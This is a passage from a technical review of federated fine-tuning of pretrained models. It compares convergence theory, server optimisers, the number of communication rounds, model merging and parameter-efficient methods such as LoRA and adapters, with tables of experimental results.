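| Dataset | α | Misaligned, pretrained start | Misaligned, random start |
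|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 12.6% | 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.3 | 15.0% | 35.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the share of misaligned filters hardly changed with α, but pretraining improved accuracy more when labels were split very unevenly across clients. The theorem implies this pattern, because the same misaligned filters reduce accuracy more when h is small.

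The substitute measure favours pretrained networks, though, because a filter that barely changes during training keeps its signs and counts as aligned, even if it was useless from the start. Nguyen and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 begins closer to its final weights than a randomly initialised one, so it would score well whether or not its filters matched any signal. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison also favours pretraining, because the pretrained weights came from ImageNet.

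### Assumptions that fail for transformers

Several conditions of the aligned-filter theorem do not hold for language models. The theorem covers two labels and one signal vector, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. In a transformer, attention mixes information from different tokens before later layers process it, and the mixture depends on weights that change during training, so there is no fixed signal patch whose sign a filter could match. The theorem also requires the patch dimension d to be at least of the order of n². With 10,000 training examples, each patch would need about 100 million entries, while the vectors inside language models have thousands. Finally, it assumes that clients differ only in their label counts, so it does not cover clients who need different answers to the same input.

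The FedAvg bound makes fewer demands, but it does need a single smoothness constant L. Crawshaw, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Unbounded Smoothness of Generalized SignSGD*, tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia text and a six-layer one trained to translate German into English. Curvature was not capped at one value. It rose with the length of the gradient, roughly as

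‖∇²F(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇F(x)‖

where F(x) is now the training loss itself and ∇²F(x) its Hessian. Different layers needed very different values of L₀ and L₁. According to *Move on Muon* (2026), the functions that make up a transformer are smooth within any bounded region of weight space, but in general no single constant covers all possible weights.

Crawshaw and colleagues proved that, under the relaxed condition, gradient descent with a constant learning rate can need a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to L₁M, where M is the largest gradient anywhere the loss is no higher than at the start. Lowering the starting loss shrinks that region, so M either falls or stays the same. A pretrained model that starts with a lower loss would therefore benefit from a smaller gap to the minimum loss and from any drop in M. The proof covers pooled training, and this argument would not apply to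 a pretrained model whose initial loss is higher.

LoRA breaks the smoothness condition even when the original loss satisfies it. For example, the loss ½(w − 1)² has curvature 1 everywhere. LoRA writes the correction to a weight matrix as a product, which in this example means w = ba. The loss becomes ½(ba − 1)², and its curvature with respect to b is a², which has no upper limit. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (Mu and Klabjan, 2025) gave the first convergence rate for ordinary LoRA training that does not assume bounded curvature in the LoRA factors. After T steps, the smallest gradient is at most of order 1/log T. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. LoRA works far better than this in practice, so the rate probably reflects the difficulty of the proof or rare bad cases.

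### Recent theory of federated fine-tuning

The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) lists the choice of starting weights among the open problems of federated learning and reports no known way to construct starting weights that guarantee convergence. Recent theory covers parts of the problem, usually by assuming one of the missing conditions or by simplifying the model.

Some analyses of federated LoRA keep the assumption that the loss is smooth. *Scaling Synthetic-Image Pre-Training for Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Vision Models* (2026) bounds the convergence of the matrices A and B separately under this assumption, and also assumes bounded gradients. Other analyses change the training method. The Fed-RAC-LoRA algorithm in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) trains a chain of low-rank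 updates one after another and has convergence guarantees for the federated case. Those guarantees do not apply to the ordinary LoRA training that most federated systems use.

Most work that drops the smoothness assumption has had to assume convexity instead. *Adaptive Federated Optimization Across Smooth and Nonsmooth Regimes* (Wang, Dadras and Yurtsever, 2026) proposes AdaFed, which can be run without knowing in advance how smooth the loss is. With exact gradients, its error falls as 1/T on smooth losses, convex or not. On nonsmooth losses the rate is about 1/√T, and the proof requires the losses to be convex. *Convergence of Distributed Adaptive Optimization with Local Updates* analyses clients that run Adam locally and allows unbounded smoothness, but only for losses that are convex or nearly so. A transformer's loss is not convex, and it is not smooth with a single constant.

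Another approach studies networks so wide that training barely changes each weight, which makes the output almost a linear function of the weights. Averaging two clients' weights then nearly averages their outputs, which removes the barriers between models. *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that the slowdown from heterogeneity vanishes as the width approaches infinity. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to pretrained transformers, though for training on pooled data. Its proof relies on the pretrained weights lying very close to some set of random weights. A network whose weights have moved that little has learned almost no new features, and useful features are the main reason to start from a pretrained model.

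*Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) is closer to the aligned-filter theorem. It studies clients that train only a prompt (a short set of input vectors) for a pretrained model that matches images to text, and it splits what they learn into signal and noise. The analysis assumes the pretrained image and text encoders already agree, so it cannot compare good and bad starting points.

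*FedFrozen* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses attention directly. In an attention layer, the query and key weights determine how much each token draws on every other token, and the value weights determine what it takes from them. The paper studies a simplified form, linear attention, and a method that trains all these weights for some warm-up rounds and then freezes the query and key weights. With those frozen and a small penalty on large value weights, the remaining problem has a single minimum. The guarantee for this frozen stage holds however much the clients differ, but it assumes that the inputs, gradients and value weights stay within fixed bounds. The guarantee also includes a constant error that more rounds do not remove.

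In this analysis, the starting model matters because it affects the freezing bias, which is the loss that would remain if the clients froze the current queries and keys and then trained the value weights perfectly. Warm-up rounds reduce this bias, but errors from client drift accumulate with every round. In Du and colleagues' simulations, the best loss attainable after freezing fell steadily during warm-up when the clients' data were similar, but fell and then rose when the data differed strongly. A well-fitting pretrained model should start with a small freezing bias, so a long warm-up would help it little and could still harm it through drift.

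That last step is an inference, and Du and colleagues' experiments on real images do not test it. Every run began from a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with no random starts for comparison. Across nine combinations of dataset and label skew, their method scored from 0.3 points below FedAvg to 2.4 points above it. They left nonlinear attention and the fine-tuning of large language models to future work.

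## Rounds, local steps and the server's optimiser

The convergence bounds suggest that clients can do more local training per round when they start from a pretrained model, but the bounds contain unknown constants, so they can't be used to choose practical settings. In experiments that start from pretrained weights, simple methods tend to do about as well as elaborate ones, although studies differ on which simple method is best.

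### Fifteen methods from two starts

Nguyen and colleagues built 15 federated methods by combining three server optimisers with five ways of training on the client. The server used plain SGD, SGD with momentum (which keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates) or Adam. The clients used one of these:

- Plain SGD on their own data.
- FedProx, which adds the penalty (μ/2)‖w − x_t‖² to the client's loss. The further the local weights w move from the shared model x_t, the harder the penalty pulls them back.
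- Normalised averaging, or FedNova, which corrects each update for the number of local steps behind it, so that a client does not count for more because it did more work.
- MimeLite, in which clients apply the server's momentum during their local steps.
- Full-batch gradient descent, in which each client computes one gradient over all its data and sends that.

They searched for good learning rates and trained for about 1,000 rounds. They ranked nine of the methods by final accuracy, leaving out normalised averaging and full-batch gradients.

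All nine methods did better from pretrained weights than from random ones after the same number of rounds. Starting from pretrained weights also changed their ranking and brought their final accuracies much closer together. No method came first on all four datasets, but FedAdam with plain SGD on the clients did consistently well from pretrained weights, especially on the two next-word prediction tasks. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that, with a pretrained start, an adaptive server optimiser matters more than any method for handling differences between clients.

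The narrower spread makes sense if drift corrections work by recovering accuracy lost to heterogeneity, because less is lost when training starts from a pretrained model. FedProx may also have been at a slight disadvantage if its penalty strength μ was not tuned. The main text lists μ among the tuned settings, but the appendix gives only one value, 0.1.

Adam probably helps for a different reason. Crawshaw and colleagues found that curvature differs greatly between the layers of a transformer, and Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Plain SGD uses the same step size for every weight, so when the clients run it, only the server can make that adjustment. The larger of the two language models in this comparison was DistilGPT2, with about 82 million weights, so the ranking may not hold for models a hundred times its size.

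### Longer, uneven and minimal local training

Extra local epochs did not hurt Nguyen and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-18, but they tested this only on CIFAR-10, and results on text give some reason for caution. *Resource-Efficient Federated Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Data* (2025) fine-tunes pretrained models on text classification with LoRA and varies how unevenly the data is split across clients. On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, plain federated LoRA lost 4.9% in accuracy when the data went from IID to highly uneven. A method that adapts how often and how deeply the server aggregates the clients' updates lost only 2.7%. How often the server averages therefore still seems to matter when training starts from a pretrained model, although the change in aggregation depth may explain some of the difference.

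Nguyen and colleagues also simulated clients of different speeds. In each round, they picked 30% of the clients at random to train for one to five local epochs, while the rest trained for one. From pretrained weights, FedAdam with plain SGD beat the methods designed for clients that do unequal amounts of local training. From random weights, FedNova beat plain SGD, and the differences between methods were larger.

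In real deployments, a phone with an old processor is slow in every round, so FedAvg permanently underweights its data. This simulation instead redrew each client's number of local epochs every round, so over a long run every client averaged 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 epochs. Most of the bias that FedNova corrects would therefore have cancelled out. The experiment is good evidence that a pretrained run tolerates random variation in local work, but it did not test permanently slow clients.

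At the other extreme, each client can send a single full-batch gradient, which took far more rounds than local training in McMahan and colleagues' experiments. On Stack Overflow and CIFAR-10, Nguyen and colleagues found that FedAdam with full-batch gradients came close to FedAdam with local SGD when the model was pretrained. A full-batch gradient takes one pass over the client's data, so it saves no computation compared with one local epoch. It does remove client drift, since clients don't update the model locally.

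This is probably because a thousand server steps are enough to adapt a model that starts close to a good solution. Federated runs on large language models rarely last a thousand rounds. Those in earlier sections lasted between 4 and 300, and with only a few server steps the clients have to do most of the learning locally.

### Robot-control models on which FedAvg beat FedAdam

Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared server methods on a much larger pretrained model, π0.5, which has 3.2 billion weights. It is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. They used an open testbed that they built for such models and LIBERO, a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. Each of eight clients had the demonstrations for five different tasks and trained all of the model's weights, taking 250 local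 steps per round for 100 rounds.

Over 400 trials each, FedAvg succeeded 390 times (97.50%), FedAdam 385 times (96.25%) and FedProx 377 times (94.25%). The five-trial difference between FedAvg and FedAdam could easily be due to chance, but the 13-trial difference between FedAvg and FedProx is less likely to be. Duan and colleagues suggest that each client's optimum was far from the shared one, and that the FedProx penalty therefore held back useful progress in every round.

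The disagreement with Nguyen and colleagues over FedAdam probably comes from the clients' optimiser. The robot clients ran AdamW, a version of Adam, so each weight already had its own step size before the server's update. Adam on the server also discards the length of the clients' updates. If every client's update were twice as long, the server's running average m_t and the square root of v_t would both double, and the step η_s · m_t / √v_t would stay the same. The server's learning rate η_s then decides how far the model moves, regardless of how far the clients moved. Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good value of η_s. Duan and colleagues used one value for FedAdam and one penalty strength for FedProx, so better tuning might have closed either gap.

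FedAdam also had little room to improve on FedAvg, which already matched pooled training on this model. The other experiments left room for improvement, but Duan and colleagues reported only FedAvg for them. The physical robots in the table are low-cost arms that stack coloured cubes.

| Model | Data behind the pretraining | Test | Pooled (%) | FedAvg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | Simulation, 8 clients | 97.0 | 97.5 |
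| GR00T N1.7 | Thousands of hours | Simulation, 8 clients | 96.8 | 91.0 |
| SmolVLA | About 100 hours | Simulation, 8 clients | 90.0 | 75.3 |
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | Physical robots, 2 sites | 70.8 | 55.0 |
| π0.5 | Over 10,000 hours | Physical robots, 3 sites | 67.8 | 43.3 |

Duan and colleagues attribute the pattern in simulation to the strength of pretraining. A strongly pretrained model needs only small updates, which average well, while SmolVLA's client models had to move far towards their own tasks. This explanation fits the evidence on averaging, but SmolVLA is also about seven times smaller than the other two models, so size could explain part of the gap.

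Strong pretraining has limits on physical robots. Federated π0.5 matched pooled training in simulation, but on physical arms it fell 16 points behind with two sites and 25 points behind with three. The arms were the same product but were calibrated differently. Between two of the sites, the recorded positions of one wrist joint differed by about 100 degrees on average and did not overlap. The federated model usually reached for the right cube but then failed to grasp it firmly or place it precisely. The same movement needs different commands at different sites, so this is close to the case in which clients need different answers to the same input.

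Federated training had one advantage in simulation. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, the federated π0.5 succeeded in 43% of trials and the pooled one in 23%. This may be because each client can memorise only the layouts of its own five tasks, and averaging then cancels much of what the clients do not share.

For language models, a comparison in *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026) also offers little support for adaptive servers. Its clients used LoRA to tune LLaMA-3.2 and OPT-1.3B to follow instructions. In one set of runs on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions, FedProx scored 37.5 on ROUGE-L (here on a scale of 0 to 100), SCAFFOLD 36.6 and FedYogi, a close relative of FedAdam, 36.3. These differences are smaller than the reported spreads of about 2 to 4 points. On FLAN, a mixture of language tasks, FedYogi scored 28.9, well behind FedProx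 at 36.2 and SCAFFOLD at 38.0. All the experiments used the same learning rate, which would put any method that needs a different one at a disadvantage.

### One round instead of three

If long local training does little harm from a pretrained start, a single round might be enough. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024) argued in *Revisiting Federated Fine-Tuning* that one round is enough, at least for large models. They fine-tuned TinyLlama and two sizes each of Gemma and Llama, ranging from 1.1 to 13 billion weights, on either MMLU, a four-choice exam, or Wizard, a collection of instructions with answers. They split each dataset at random among ten clients. In a third setting, which they call strongly non-IID, ten clients held MMLU questions and ten others held Wizard.

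The comparison kept the total local work equal. In the ordinary version, clients trained for one or two epochs in each of three rounds. In the one-round version, they did all those epochs without a break and the server averaged once. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-13b on MMLU and on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. The first row is the untuned model's score (round zero).

| Method and training data | MMLU, one round | MMLU, three rounds | ARC, one round | ARC, three rounds |
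|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.23 | 46.23 | 51.79 | 51.79 |
| LoRA, MMLU | 48.40 | 47.22 | 56.40 | 55.72 |
| LoRA, Wizard | 47.93 | 46.83 | 58.11 | 55.72 |
| LoRA, both | 47.43 | 46.82 | 56.74 | 55.63 |
| All weights, MMLU | 48.30 | 50.24 | 44.62 | 42.41 |
| All weights, Wizard | 39.62 | 42.12 | 45.05 | 47.57 |
| All weights, both | 29.76 | 32.91 | 40.21 | 42.75 |

With LoRA, one round beat three in all six comparisons. But fine-tuning on Wizard raised the MMLU score by only 1.7 points in one round and 0.6 in three, so MMLU is a weak test of whether extra rounds help. ARC Challenge is better evidence, because fine-tuning on Wizard added 6.3 points in one round and 3.9 in three, a difference of 28 answers on the 1,172 test questions.

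A smaller model, Gemma-2b, gave the opposite result in the setting where the clients differed most. With LoRA on both datasets, its MMLU score rose from 34.63% to 37.69% after three rounds but only to 35.14% after one, about a sixth of the improvement. Wang and colleagues predict that smaller models lose more from a single round, but Gemma-2b is still a pretrained model with two billion weights.

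When clients trained all the weights, Llama-13b also scored two to three points lower on MMLU with one round than with three in every comparison. But most of these runs, those trained on Wizard or on both datasets, scored below the untuned model, and the mixed runs ended not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Their learning rate or amount of training was probably wrong, so they are a poor test of how many rounds a well-run project needs.

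The chat results also raise doubts about the three-round runs. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 marks a model's answers out of ten, Llama-13b scored 2.69 untuned, 2.68 after three rounds of LoRA on Wizard, and 4.27 after one round. It would be odd if the same amount of local training had no effect when split into three rounds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learning rate decayed differently in the two versions. If so, the comparison measures the effect of the learning-rate schedule as well as the number of rounds. Their Llama-7b scores also raise doubts, because the three-round LoRA run on Wizard scores 3.27 in their table of chat scores, but a plot of the score by round for the same model and dataset reaches about 3.90 at round three.

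Random splits also favour a single round, because clients with random samples of one dataset have nearly the same loss and their updates point in similar directions. On Wizard, the models that individual Llama-7b clients trained alone scored only slightly below the average of all ten, and some matched it. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that one aggregation captures most of the available gain. It could equally mean that a tenth of the data was enough and federated training added little. Even in the mixed setting, each client had nine others holding the same kind of data.

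### The bound on the one-round error

Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why one round should work for large models. Let ε be the difference between the total change in the weights after one long round and after T ordinary rounds. They prove, ignoring learning rates, that

‖ε‖ ≤ L τ T k m ‖w₀‖

Here L is the smoothness constant, k is the number of local steps per round, m is the number of clients, and ‖w₀‖ is the length of the starting weight vector. The symbol τ, which had a different meaning earlier, is now the greatest distance any model moves from w₀, as a fraction of ‖w₀‖.

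The proof compares one client's gradients in the two versions:

1. For the first k steps the two versions are identical. After that, a client in the one-round version continues from its own weights, while a client in the T-round version restarts from the average.
2. By the definition of L, the two gradients at a given step differ by at most L times the distance between the two sets of weights.
3. Both sets of weights lie within τ‖w₀‖ of the start, and the proof uses τ‖w₀‖ as the limit on the distance between them.
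4. Adding up at most Tk steps for each of m clients gives the bound.

Step 3 of the proof contains a small error. Two points within τ‖w₀‖ of the start can be on opposite sides of it, so they can be up to 2τ‖w₀‖ apart. The theorem still holds because the proof is looser than necessary elsewhere. The server averages the clients' updates instead of adding them, so the factor m is unnecessary, and the two versions differ in only (T − 1)k steps. The corrected bound is 2Lτ(T − 1)k‖w₀‖, which is smaller than the published one whenever there are at least two clients.

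A more serious problem is that the assumption about τ alone bounds the distance between the two final models. If every model stays within τ‖w₀‖ of the start, the two are at most 2τ‖w₀‖ apart. The published bound improves on this only if LTkm is less than 2. Wang and colleagues list 5,625 total steps for Llama-13b, so with ten clients L would have to be below 0.00004. Putting the learning rate back into the sum raises the limit on L to about 0.1 at the rate they used for LoRA and about 1 at the rate for full fine-tuning. Either way, the bound concerns only the distance between the two models, and a small distance guarantees similar accuracy only if the loss is flat between them.

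Estimates of L and τ for several networks were much smaller for large language models than for small networks. The estimate of L uses the gradients at only the start and end of training, so it does not limit how high the curvature could be in between. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of size from that of pretraining. The small networks include a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 390,600 steps, about 70 times as many as Llama-13b took. A small pretrained network fine-tuned for a few thousand steps might also have a small bound.

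### What a single round saves

Over T rounds, the server and m clients exchange 2mTS of data, where S is the size of the model. Wang and colleagues give the size of Llama-13b as 50 gigabytes, so with ten clients the total is 3,000 gigabytes over three rounds and 1,000 over one.

These figures apply to clients that send all the weights, where three rounds mostly gave better results than one. With LoRA, clients need to send only the small correction. If LoRA covers two weight matrices in each layer, a common choice, the rank of 16 that Wang and colleagues used gives about 13 million trainable weights for Llama-13b, or some 50 megabytes. Three rounds would take about 3 gigabytes and one round about 1, and few hospitals or banks would give up accuracy to save 2 gigabytes.

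With a single round, the server can also add each client's update when it arrives, without waiting for the slowest client. Llama-7b's chat score rose as the updates from ten clients came in one after another. Having fewer exchanges also helps protect privacy because an attacker has less information to use.

### One merge or several when clients have different tasks

Work on model merging provides a better test on skewed text data. In *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, Im, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four copies of a language model, each on 1,000 examples from a different task: following instructions, mathematics, questions in several languages, or safety. They merged the copies either once at the end or five times along the way, sending the merged model back to all four each time, with the same total number of updates. In federated terms, this compares one round with five, using clients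 that differ far more than in a random split.

The comparison covers four models and four merging methods, none of them plain FedAvg. Task Arithmetic adds up the clients' updates and multiplies the sum by a tuned factor. The other three methods also drop some entries of the updates, such as those that conflict between tasks. The table shows averages over the four methods, with scores normalised so that tasks of different difficulty count comparably.

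| Model | One merge | Five merges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.05 | 1.11 |

Merging five times gave better results in 15 of the 16 combinations of method and model. The gain on Llama-3.1-8B was no smaller than on the models with two or three billion weights, so these results do not support the idea that larger models need fewer rounds. The gains were uneven across tasks. With Task Arithmetic on Llama-3.2-3B, the average rose from 0.706 to 0.857, but instruction following fell from 0.583 to 0.375 and safety from 1.122 to 0.878.

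Several rounds also let the server identify which clients the merged model serves badly. Im and colleagues use this in METIS. Each client measures how much local training reduces its loss from that of the last merged model. The server gives more weight to clients with a large drop, since the merge lost the most of their knowledge, and then discards entries of the merged update on which too few tasks agree. On Llama-3.2-3B this raised the average to 1.015, compared with 0.945 for the best of the other methods after five merges. The correction is impossible with a single merge because there is no earlier merged model to measure against.

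A study on medical data found a milder version of the same result. In *Flow of Knowledge*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave three clients medical exams from China, the United States and India, with questions in Chinese or English, and trained LoRA weights for three rounds. They found that the averaged model could do worse than the best single client's model after the first round, and that later rounds made up the difference, but they do not give the scores after round one. The final gain from sharing was small. On Qwen3-1.7B, mean accuracy across the three exams was 44.5% before fine-tuning, 52.4% for the best single client's model and 53.6% for the federated model. The gain was even smaller on two models with eight billion weights.

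*Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) reports scores for a pretrained model that matches medical images to text. The measure is AUC, the probability that the model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The untuned model scored 0.687, the best single client's model 0.776, one round of federated training 0.781 and five rounds 0.802. One round therefore gave about four fifths of the five-round improvement over the untuned model, but it beat the best client training alone by only 0.005, compared with 0.026 after five rounds. FedProx scored 0.799, no better than FedAvg. Each score comes from a single run.

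Zou and colleagues gave each client a different commonsense dataset, and their federated model was still improving substantially between rounds 50 and 300. The extra rounds also added training, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of averaging more often.

### How long a client can train alone

Doing the same total work in one round means longer local training, and evidence from model merging suggests that this makes the combined model worse even when training starts from pretrained weights. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a shared pretrained start generally keeps models connected when fine-tuning is of moderate length. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) measured where that moderate range ends by fine-tuning copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million weights, on seven text tasks for between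 2 and 2,048 steps and then merging the seven copies once.

The individual copies kept improving, from 78.2% accuracy on their own tasks at 256 steps to 81.9% at 2,048. Nearly all the merging methods did best at 256 steps and had lost 2.4 to 4.6 points by 2,048. Horoi and colleagues traced the loss to the late steps, when each copy mostly memorises a few difficult examples. Merging erases that knowledge, and the weight changes that encode it interfere with the other tasks. They saw the same rise and fall with Task Arithmetic in T5 models with up to three billion weights, and the damage was greater with LoRA.

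Plain averaging was the exception, as its accuracy rose to 65.2% at 1,024 steps and stayed there, although it was below the other methods overall. FedAvg uses plain averaging, so a long single round may harm it less than these results suggest. The finding about LoRA is harder to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results, where a single round suited LoRA better than full fine-tuning. The tasks may explain the difference, because Horoi and colleagues merged models trained for seven separate tasks, while most of Wang and colleagues' clients shared one task.

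*Effects of Pre-Training on One-Shot Federated Learning* (Limozin, 2025), a student project on images, tested whether pretraining still shrinks the heterogeneity gap when there is only one round. It trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, comparing very uneven label mixes (α = 0.05) with fairly even ones (α = 1). With many rounds of FedAdam, pretraining reduced the gap by 4.79 points, from 18.68 to 13.89. With one round, it reduced the gap by only 0.45 points, from about 10.5 to 10.0.

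Limozin suggests that long local training moves each client's model out of the loss basin where the pretrained weights started. This is possible, since the clients trained for 500 epochs and language models usually train for only a few. But the one-round system did not average the clients' weights. It kept all 20 networks and trained a small additional network to combine their predictions. Separate basins do not directly harm such an ensemble, because it never uses weights that lie between those of two clients. A simpler explanation is that 500 epochs on a few classes made each client's model unreliable on the other classes, whichever weights it started from.

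## Which parameters are frozen, shared or kept by the client

A client can keep most of the model it receives frozen for the whole run and train only a small part, which cuts the traffic in every round. The loss in accuracy depends on what the frozen weights contain, and therefore on the starting model.

If training starts from random weights, any frozen weights stay random. Sidahmed, Xu and colleagues at Google tested this in *Efficient and Private Federated Learning with Partially Trainable Networks* (2021). The server and clients generated the frozen weights from a shared random seed, so those weights did not have to be sent. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with only 2.2% of its weights trained reached 79.5% accuracy, against 83.7% with full training, and the clients exchanged 46 times less data. A transformer trained to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts was more sensitive to freezing.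 Freezing about a quarter of its weights lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 23.2%, a relative loss of about 5%, which is similar to the loss from freezing 98% of the image network.

A pretrained language model already has useful features, so clients can freeze more than 99% of its weights and still adapt it. But unlike random weights, pretrained weights can't be regenerated from a seed, so every client has to download them once.

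### What a client trains, sends and holds in memory

The weights of a federated model fall into three groups:

- frozen weights, which no client changes;
- shared weights, which clients train and send to the server for averaging;
- private weights, which each client trains and keeps.

Let u stand for the frozen weights, s for the shared ones and v_i for client i's private ones. Training then looks for the s and v_i that minimise

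p₁F₁(u, s, v₁) + … + p_mF_m(u, s, v_m)

Ordinary FedAvg is the case in which every weight is shared.

LoRA can make the shared group small. For example, a layer of a large language model might contain a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, LoRA represents the change to that matrix as the product of a 4,096 by 16 matrix B and a 16 by 4,096 matrix A. Together, A and B have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many as the full matrix.

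LoRA reduces what a client trains and sends, but the client still has to run the full model. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Federated Foundation Models Fine-Tuning with Heterogeneous Compressed Clients* that a LoRA client must load all the weights of Llama-2-7B, which alone fill more than 13 gigabytes of GPU memory. Training every weight with Adam would also require a gradient and two running averages per weight, bringing the total to about 52 gigabytes at the same precision. With LoRA on two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, the trainable part adds less than 0.1 gigabytes to the 13. Both methods need further memory for the intermediate results of each training step.

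Sidahmed and colleagues quote estimated phone connection speeds of 0.75 megabytes a second for downloads and 0.25 for uploads. At those speeds, a client would need nearly five hours to download the 13 gigabytes and, if it trained every weight, more than 14 hours to upload its result in each round. The LoRA weights total about 17 megabytes, so a client could download and upload them in about a minute and a half.

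Peak memory can fall much less than the number of trained weights. In one set of measurements, training 2.2% of ResNet-18's weights instead of all of them reduced peak memory only from 565 to 506 mebibytes, and the time per round from 20.5 to 16.2 seconds.

### Ways to train a small part of the model

Besides LoRA, the main options are to train only the last layer, small inserted layers called adapters, a prompt or prefix, or the bias terms (BitFit). An adapter multiplies a vector of length d inside the network by a d by r matrix to shrink it to length r, applies a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to expand it back to length d. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the two matrices have 131,072 weights, the same number as in the LoRA example. A prompt or prefix is a set of trainable vectors that the client attaches in front of the input. Bias terms are constants that many layers add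 to their outputs.

| Method | What the client trains and sends | Work on the client |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Computes and stores a gradient for every weight |
| Last layer only | The output layer | Runs the frozen model forwards, and can save the features for reuse |
| Adapters | Small layers inserted in each block | Passes gradients back through the frozen layers |
| Prompt or prefix | Vectors in front of the input | Passes gradients back through the frozen layers and processes a longer input |
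| BitFit | The bias terms | Passes gradients back through the frozen layers |
| LoRA | The matrices A and B | Passes gradients back through the frozen layers |

All these clients store the whole pretrained model. Training only the last layer takes much less computation than the other methods because clients don't have to backpropagate through the frozen layers. If a client runs each example through the frozen model once and saves the result, later passes over its data take almost no computation. For classification, clients that use one of the other methods that train few parameters normally train and send a new output layer too.

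### How much accuracy small modules lose

Nguyen and colleagues started from pretrained models and compared training only the last layer with training every layer. Last-layer training came close to full fine-tuning on Stack Overflow but was much worse on CIFAR-10. However, the two last layers differ in size and pretraining. For Stack Overflow, DistilGPT2's output layer connects 768 features to 50,257 tokens, so it has about 39 million weights, nearly half the model's total, and pretraining had already fitted it to predict the next token. The CIFAR-10 output layer has only about 5,000 weights and starts from random values, and its input features were learned from larger photographs.

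*FedPETuning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) makes the broadest comparison on text. It fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on six GLUE tasks, with 100 rounds of FedAvg, one local epoch per round and moderately uneven label mixes across clients (α = 1). It tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged five runs. The table shows the mean of the six scores listed in the paper. The paper's own averages are about four points lower, but they rank the federated methods in the same order.

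| Method | Pooled | Federated | Pooling gap | Reduction in data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 87.5 | 87.0 | 0.5 | – |
| Adapters | 88.8 | 86.2 | 2.6 | 60 times |
| LoRA | 88.3 | 84.8 | 3.5 | 141 times |
| Prefix | 86.2 | 82.3 | 3.9 | 12 times |
| BitFit | 86.6 | 82.0 | 4.6 | 190 times |

Adapters and LoRA beat full fine-tuning on pooled data, so they have enough capacity for these tasks. They fall behind only in federated training. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues made the clients' label mixes more uneven (α = 0.1), every method lost accuracy, but adapters and LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning.

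Much of LoRA's shortfall came from the two smallest datasets, where it trailed full fine-tuning by an average of 4.6 points, compared with one point on the four larger tasks. The smallest, RTE, has 2,241 training examples, or about 22 for each of 100 clients, and LoRA's scores on it varied by several points between runs. With ten clients, each with ten times as much data, adapters came within 0.3 points of full fine-tuning on the three smallest tasks.

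Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FedYolo*, found the opposite on images. They used four sizes of vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The largest has 303 million weights, and its adapters and output layer have 418,000. Twenty clients each had 100 images from CIFAR-100. When each client's images came from only five of the 100 classes instead of all of them, the smallest model lost 40.5% of its accuracy with full fine-tuning and 19.7% with adapters. The largest model lost 8.5% with adapters.

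Differences between the two experiments could explain the disagreement. A client that adjusts millions of weights on 100 images can easily overfit, and adapters limit that risk. The learning rate may also have mattered, because full fine-tuning usually needs a lower rate than adapters do. Zhang, Li and colleagues used the same rate for both, at least when comparing how much communication each needs. They also found that the difference between the approaches generally shrank as the model grew, so the result for the smallest model, with 5.5 million weights, may not apply to language models.

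Evidence from models with billions of weights is less clear. *DECA* (2026), which proposes a way to train all of a language model's weights on non-IID data, describes the gap between partial and full fine-tuning as a remaining bottleneck. Full fine-tuning has more capacity but is easier to get wrong, as probably happened in Wang, Tian and colleagues' runs on Llama-13b. Comparing LoRA with a badly tuned full run can make LoRA look better than it is.

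### A last layer that needs only one round

When clients freeze everything except the last layer and measure mistakes by squared error, federated training reduces to an exact calculation. For each example, the frozen model produces a list of d features. Client i stacks these lists as the rows of a matrix X_i. It records the labels in a matrix Y_i, with one column per class and a 1 in the column of the correct class. Let X and Y be the matrices that would result from stacking all the clients' rows. Ridge regression chooses the output weights W that minimise

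‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the constant λ penalises large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

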